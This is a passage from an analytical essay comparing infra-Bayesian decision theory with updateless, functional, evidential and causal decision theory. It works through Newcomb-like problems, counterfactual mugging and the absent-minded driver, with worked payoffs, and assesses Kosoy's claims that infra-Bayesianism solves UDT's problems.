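Kosoy and Appel compare their agent with updateless decision theory (UDT), which is about eleven years older than infra-Bayesianism. Functional decision theory (FDT) is closely related to UDT, and Kosoy told Filan that people sometimes use one name for the other. She also claimed that infra-Bayesianism solves the problems these theories were invented to solve. That claim depends largely on how infra-Bayesianism handles a question that both theories leave open.

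### Updateless decision theory

According to the *Timeline of decision theory*, Vladimir Nesov introduced counterfactual mugging in March 2009, and Wei Dai published the first version of UDT that August, before it had a name. *Towards a New Decision Theory* (Dai, 2009) considers an artificial agent's decision algorithm S, which has access to its own source code. S receives an input X, which contains all its memories and observations, and returns an output.

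Dai asks what would follow if S returned Y instead of Z on input X. Any program that calls S with that input would then receive Y. So would any program that calls a different routine with that input, if the routine always gives the same answers as S. Omega's simulation of the agent could be such a routine. Dai treats the physical universe as another program that calls S.

The designer gives S a list of programs that the universe might be, and a utility function U over the ways in which they might run. Let E be a record of how all of them run. For each possible output Y, S forms a probability distribution P_Y over these records, and it returns the Y that maximises

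Σ P_Y(E) U(E), over all E.

S never rules out programs because of what it has observed. If a program doesn't depend on what S returns for X, it adds the same amount to every option, so S can ignore it. Dai uses an urn of five red and five white balls to show that this approach can reproduce ordinary Bayesian prediction. To get the best average score over all possible orders of drawing the balls, S must predict red with probability 4/9 after one red ball has been drawn, as a Bayesian would.

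Dai writes counterfactual mugging as a short program with a coin, in which Omega's prediction is a function of S. Suppose S judges that Omega would expect payment with probability p₁ if S pays on heads, and with probability p₀ if S refuses. Paying has an expected cost of 0.5 × $100 and an expected gain of 0.5 × (p₁ − p₀) × $10,000. S should therefore pay if p₁ − p₀ is above 0.01, a threshold that even a poor predictor can meet.

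This rule chooses the output for one input at a time. That causes trouble in the variation described earlier, where Omega asks for money on both sides of the coin. If S expects that it would refuse on tails, it will refuse on heads too. Dai revised the rule in 2010, and McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, states the revised version. S now gives every possible map f from inputs to outputs the value

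EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) U(E), over all E,

where M(f, E) is the probability of E if S implements f. S finds the best map once and then returns whatever that map prescribes for its input. Because it chooses both answers together, it pays on both sides. A map of this kind is a policy, so the revised rule is the one that Theorem 6, Appel's result on "Maximin UDT", extends to worst-case choice.

### Functional decision theory

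Yudkowsky and Soares describe an agent's decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function that takes beliefs and goals and returns an act. An agent using functional decision theory (FDT) chooses the output that would lead to the best outcome if the function returned it everywhere it is computed.

One example is a prisoner's dilemma between an agent and a twin who reasons exactly the same way. Each gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. A CDT agent defects, because its choice doesn't affect the twin's choice and defecting brings $1,000 more whatever the twin does. An FDT agent cooperates, because it and its twin compute the same function and will get the same answer.

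An EDT agent also cooperates, so Yudkowsky and Soares use the smoking lesion problem to separate the two theories. In this problem, a lesion makes people love smoking and gives 99% of those who have it a fatal cancer. 1% of people without the lesion also get the cancer, and smoking itself is harmless. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent and avoiding cancer is worth $1,000,000. CDT and FDT agents smoke, but a standard EDT agent doesn't, because smoking would be evidence that it has the lesion.

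According to Yudkowsky and Soares, the smoking lesion problem differs from Newcomb's problem because Omega has a model of the agent and the lesion doesn't. They compare Omega and the agent to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both adding 6288 and 1048. Neither calculator affects the other, but if both work properly they show the same number. Yudkowsky and Soares say that two systems that compute the same function *subjunctively depend* on it. The correlation between smoking and cancer is only statistical, so an FDT agent ignores it when comparing its options.

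### What would follow from a different output

To use either theory, an agent must know what the world would be like if its algorithm returned a different output. Suppose S is deterministic and refuses to pay on heads. Then "S pays on heads" is false in the same way as "6288 + 1048 = 7337". We can't use standard logic to work out what would be true if a false mathematical statement were true, because anything follows from a contradiction. A CDT agent avoids this difficulty by supposing that only its physical act is different and holding the past fixed. An FDT agent has to suppose that a mathematical fact is different, and there is no agreed method for deciding which other facts should change with it.

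The *5-and-10 problem* shows how this can go wrong. An agent can take a $5 note or a $10 note, and it decides by searching for proofs about its own source code. Suppose it proves that it gets $5 if it takes the $5 note and nothing if it takes the $10 note. It then takes the $5 note. This proof may be valid, because the agent doesn't take the $10 note, and in formal logic any "if" statement with a false condition is true.

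In Dai's formulation, S has a "mathematical intuition subroutine" that somehow supplies P_Y, and Dai calls the treatment of logical uncertainty an open problem. M has the same role in McAllister's formula. *Another attempt to explain UDT* states explicitly that in counterfactual mugging, the agent's decision affects both branches "by assumption".

Subjunctive dependence settles the clearest cases, such as the twin. It is less clear how the concept applies to a predictor who works from notes about the agent without running the agent's decision function. Yudkowsky and Soares say that the interdependence is weaker in this case but still exists. To calculate with it, an agent would need to know how much weaker it is.

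### What infra-Bayesianism puts in its place

The infra-Bayesian agent's hypothesis gives a set of possible outcomes for each policy, including those it won't follow, so the agent doesn't need to reason from a false statement about its own program. In the 5-and-10 problem, which Appel remarks "falls immediately", the hypothesis pairs taking the $10 note with getting $10, so the agent takes that note.

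Encoding a predictor as a set of environments doesn't require a theory of what would happen if the agent took an impossible action either, as long as contradicting the prediction leads to an outcome that is bad for Murphy.

But someone still has to supply the policy-dependent environment ν, which specifies what Omega does with each kind of agent. The smoking lesion problem shows why this choice matters. Suppose that, among the people observed so far, everyone with the lesion smoked and nobody else did. Smokers then averaged $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $11,000, and abstainers averaged 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. These are the expected payoffs for two-boxing and one-boxing against an Omega who is right 99% of the time.

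The infra-Bayesian agent will abstain if the modeller enters these figures in ν as the results of the two policies, and will smoke if the modeller gives cancer the same probability under both. Its choice rule does not determine which ν is right. Yudkowsky and Soares at least offer a reason for treating the two problems differently, which is that only Omega models the agent. For a single play, infra-Bayesianism assumes the dependence that UDT and FDT are supposed to explain.

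In repeated play, by contrast, the agent can test whether the outcome depends on its policy. If it faced the smoking decision many times, with a new chance of having the lesion each time, and smoked on a fixed schedule, it would find cancer equally common in the rounds with and without smoking. In repeated games against Omega, the contents of Box B would depend on its policy. An agent with both hypotheses in its prior could therefore tell the two situations apart without knowing how Omega works.

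Kosoy told Filan that discussions of Newcomb-like problems usually start from a causal diagram, whereas she asks what model an agent would arrive at by playing the game repeatedly. This replaces a question about mathematics with a question about evidence, and I think it is a real advance for problems that repeat. It doesn't help an agent that knows Omega has a copy of its source code but has never played against Omega. FDT is meant to let such an agent infer that the prediction depends on its choice. An infra-Bayesian learner in the same position can rely only on its prior, unless it uses a variant such as infra-Bayesian physicalism, in which agents have beliefs about programs.

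Kosoy also mentioned Turing infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning, her extension for reasoning about mathematics. The agent learns about mathematics by running programs on a computer, which it treats as part of its environment. She said this handles *logical* counterfactual mugging, where Omega replaces the coin with a calculation whose result only looks random. An agent that works out the calculation learns that the other branch was never possible, and Dai's S would need its mathematical intuition to decide what to do then. Kosoy called her treatment elegant but didn't work through the example in the interview.

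The following table compares the four theories.

| | Evidential | Functional | Updateless | Infra-Bayesian |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What the agent chooses | An act, given what it has observed | The output of its decision function | An output for its input (2009), or a whole policy (2010) | A whole policy |
| How a prediction depends on the agent | The act is evidence about the prediction | Agent and predictor compute the same function, or nearly | The prediction is a logical consequence of the output | The hypothesis has an entry for each policy, and wrong predictions are bad for Murphy |
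| How the agent treats uncertainty | Probabilities | Probabilities | Probabilities, including for mathematical facts | Probabilities over hypotheses, and the worst case within each |
| Learning | The agent's beliefs are given | The agent's beliefs are given | Bayesian prediction in the urn example, but no general guarantee | Regret guarantees for learnable collections of hypotheses |

### Why the verdicts sometimes match evidential theory

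The infra-Bayesian agent one-boxes in Newcomb's problem, as an EDT agent does, but the two disagree about XOR blackmail and counterfactual mugging. To see why, suppose there is only one policy-dependent environment and Omega predicts correctly. Let o be what the agent observes before it acts. The expected utility of a policy π is then

P_π(o) × E[U | o, π] + P_π(not o) × E[U | not o, π].

The infra-Bayesian agent compares policies by this whole sum. An EDT agent that has already observed o compares them only by E[U | o, π], ignoring the probability of o, which may depend on the policy, and what would have happened without o.

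| Problem and policy | Chance of the observation | Average payoff with it | Average payoff without it | Whole policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Newcomb, one-box | 1 | $1,000,000 | none | $1,000,000 |
| Newcomb, two-box | 1 | $1,000 | none | $1,000 |
| XOR blackmail, pay | 0.99 | −$1,000 | −$1,000,000 | −$10,990 |
| XOR blackmail, refuse | 0.01 | −$1,000,000 | $0 | −$10,000 |
| Counterfactual mugging, pay | 0.5 | −$100 | $10,000 | $4,950 |
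| Counterfactual mugging, refuse | 0.5 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

In Newcomb's problem, the agent observes nothing relevant before it chooses, so the payoff given the observation equals the payoff of the whole policy. In XOR blackmail, the EDT agent compares −$1,000 with −$1,000,000 and pays, ignoring that an agent who pays receives the letter 99 times as often. In counterfactual mugging, the request is equally likely under both policies, and the EDT agent goes wrong because it ignores the $10,000 on tails.

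An EDT agent that chose its whole policy before observing anything would agree with the infra-Bayesian agent in all three problems. The disagreement therefore comes from updating, not from whether decisions should be based on correlations or causes.

In some versions of transparent Newcomb, EDT makes no recommendation. In the full-box-dependent version with a perfect Omega, an agent that sees a full box has to calculate its expected payoff conditional on the box being full and the agent taking both boxes. This condition has probability zero, so the expected payoff is undefined. The same thing happens in the empty-box-dependent version when an agent sees an empty box and considers taking it alone. A milder case arises in the original Newcomb problem, where Yudkowsky and Soares note that EDT recommends one-boxing unless the agent is already certain that it will two-box.

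Infra-Bayesian hypotheses avoid this because a belief function has an entry for a policy even if the agent is certain not to follow it.

A little noise makes the EDT calculation possible but doesn't improve its result. With the noisy Omega described earlier and an error rate of 1%, an EDT agent that sees a full box compares $1,001,000 with $1,000,000 and takes both boxes. It earns 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000 on average, while the best policies earn $1,000,000.

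### The verdicts compared

Gelb compares the recommendations of CDT, EDT and infra-Bayesian decision theory for six problems. The table below adds FDT and UDT. "Yes" means the theory recommends the policy with the lowest expected loss against a real Omega. The infra-Bayesian column assumes the agent's hypothesis is a set of environments.

| Problem | CDT | EDT | FDT | UDT | Infra-Bayesian |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
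| Newcomb's problem | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| XOR blackmail | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Counterfactual mugging | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Transparent, empty-box-dependent | No | Undefined | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Transparent, full-box-dependent | No | Undefined | Yes | Yes | No |
| The same, with occasional errors | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, over enough episodes |

In the FDT column, the entries for Newcomb's problem and blackmail come from Yudkowsky and Soares, who argue for one-boxing and say that FDT agents resist blackmail. The entries for counterfactual mugging and the empty-box-dependent problem are based on Gelb's statement that FDT gives the best recommendation in all her examples. Dai works through counterfactual mugging for UDT, and the other UDT entries follow from choosing the policy with the highest expected utility. All the FDT and UDT entries assume that the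 agent correctly judges how Omega's prediction depends on its choice, but neither theory explains how the agent does this.

The table's entries are based on how well the agents who use each decision theory fare, which is the standard Yudkowsky and Soares use. A "Yes" also doesn't mean that everyone considers the recommendation rational. *On Functional Decision Theory*, a critical discussion of Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, sets out the two-boxer's familiar case for taking both transparent boxes.

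Gelb remarks that the infra-Bayesian rule can be seen as an approximation to FDT, with the advantage that it can run as code in a learning agent. This is a fair summary of the table, since the two columns differ outright in only one entry. "Approximation" is also accurate for the noisy problem, because the infra-Bayesian worst-case loss approaches the best possible loss as the number of episodes grows.

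In the full-box-dependent problem with a perfect Omega, though, the gap never closes, however long the agent plays. The smoking lesion is another exception, because the infra-Bayesian agent smokes only if its hypothesis already treats cancer as independent of its policy. FDT isn't precise enough to measure how much the two theories differ in general, and Gelb compares only their recommendations.

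The advantage that Gelb claims is also still mostly potential, because the first implementation covers little and there is no efficient algorithm for the encoding. However, a programmer could write down the infra-Bayesian rule for a small problem without first inventing a mathematical intuition subroutine.

### Two muggers

Each problem in the table has a single known Omega, so none of them tests worst-case choice itself. In an example invented to test it, an agent is about to play counterfactual mugging but doesn't know which of two muggers it faces, both of them perfect predictors. The usual mugger pays $10,000 on tails to agents who would hand over $100 on heads. The contrary mugger also asks for $100 on heads, but pays $10,000 on tails only to agents who would refuse.

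| Policy | Usual mugger | Contrary mugger | Worst case | Average, with 60% on the usual mugger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pay | $4,950 | −$50 | −$50 | $2,950 |
| Refuse | $0 | $5,000 | $0 | $2,000 |

If the agent's hypothesis is the set of both muggers, it refuses, because the worst case is $0 for refusing and −$50 for paying. A Bayesian UDT agent pays if it gives the usual mugger a probability above 50.5%. Both agents are updateless, in that each keeps to its plan after the coin lands heads.

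When a hypothesis contains several policy-dependent environments, the UDT in Theorem 6 is a worst-case version that Dai didn't propose. The infra-Bayesian agent here gives up a good chance of $4,950 to avoid an expected loss of $50, which looks timid. In return, it is guaranteed at least $0 on average whichever mugger it meets, while the Bayesian's expected $2,950 depends on its 60% probability being accurate.

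An infra-Bayesian modeller who trusts the 60% figure can treat the two muggers as separate hypotheses with prior weights of 0.6 and 0.4. Paying then scores $2,950 and refusing scores $2,000, so the agent pays.

The disagreement also tends to disappear in a long game against one mugger. The agent can pay until the coin first lands tails. If it then receives $10,000, it is facing the usual mugger and should keep paying; otherwise it should refuse from then on. This plan averages close to $4,950 a round in the worst case, so even the agent with both muggers in one set will adopt it. But if the set also allows the mugger to change from round to round, the agent can learn nothing about the next round from the last. It then refuses every time and is guaranteed only $0.

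### The absent-minded driver

Appel's 2020 account left out the absent-minded driver problem, in which a driver cannot tell two junctions apart. Suppose turning off at the first junction has utility 0, turning off at the second has utility 4, and never turning off has utility 1.

Dai's approach fits this problem naturally. The world is a program that calls S with the same input at both junctions, so a single output settles what happens at both. Always turning off is worth 0 and always driving on is worth 1. If S may instead return a probability p of driving on, its expected utility is

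4p(1 − p) + p²,

which is highest at p = 2/3, where it is 4/3.

The driver's sequence of observations is longer at the second junction than at the first, so an infra-Bayesian policy can prescribe a different action at each. The driver would go straight on at the first junction, turn off at the second and get a payoff of 4. He would no longer be absent-minded, so this encoding does not solve the original problem.

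Later infra-Bayesian work hasn't clearly changed this. Gelb's policies also depend on the whole sequence of observations, and neither Gelb's examples nor the experiments by Aryal and colleagues include the absent-minded driver problem. A modeller could treat the whole trip as one step, in which the driver chooses among coins with different biases and ν gives the probability of each destination for each coin. The agent would then choose the coin with p = 2/3. But the modeller would have put the loss of memory into ν by hand, and the theory would still have no account of an agent that forgets.

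### How much of the older problem it solves

Besides claiming that infra-Bayesianism solves the problems UDT was invented for, Kosoy told Filan that UDT "was not formally mathematically defined until infra-Bayesianism".

UDT was arguably unfinished. Dai's rule is precise except for the probabilities P_Y, and specifying those is the whole difficulty. An early LessWrong commenter similarly complained that UDT is consistent almost by definition and gives little guidance on how to choose a strategy. Yudkowsky and Soares give FDT a more technical formulation, but it still needs an account of what depends on the agent's decision function.

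Infra-Bayesianism doesn't fill that gap in the way Dai had in mind. If ν is known, choosing the policy with the highest expected utility in ν already defines UDT fully. If ν is unknown, Dai wanted S to work out the consequences of its output by reasoning about programs. Kosoy and Appel instead show how an agent could learn from experience to act well. That is probably more useful for an agent that has to find out what kind of world it is in.

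Kosoy also gave Filan a more exact version of her claim about solving these problems, saying that if a finite problem with a predictor repeats, is pseudocausal, and corresponds to a hypothesis in the agent's prior, the agent's payoff will converge to that of the UDT policy. Gelb's theorem and Appel's result on learnable collections together support something close to this, provided the collection of hypotheses is learnable. Her claim doesn't cover a single encounter with an unfamiliar predictor, which is how philosophers usually pose these problems.

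Filan also asked whether infra-Bayesianism would do badly on any similar problems besides transparent Newcomb. Kosoy said she didn't think so, and called the approach very general. The absent-minded driver is a reason to doubt that answer, since the problem can be stated directly in Dai's UDT but not with the standard infra-Bayesian definition of a policy.
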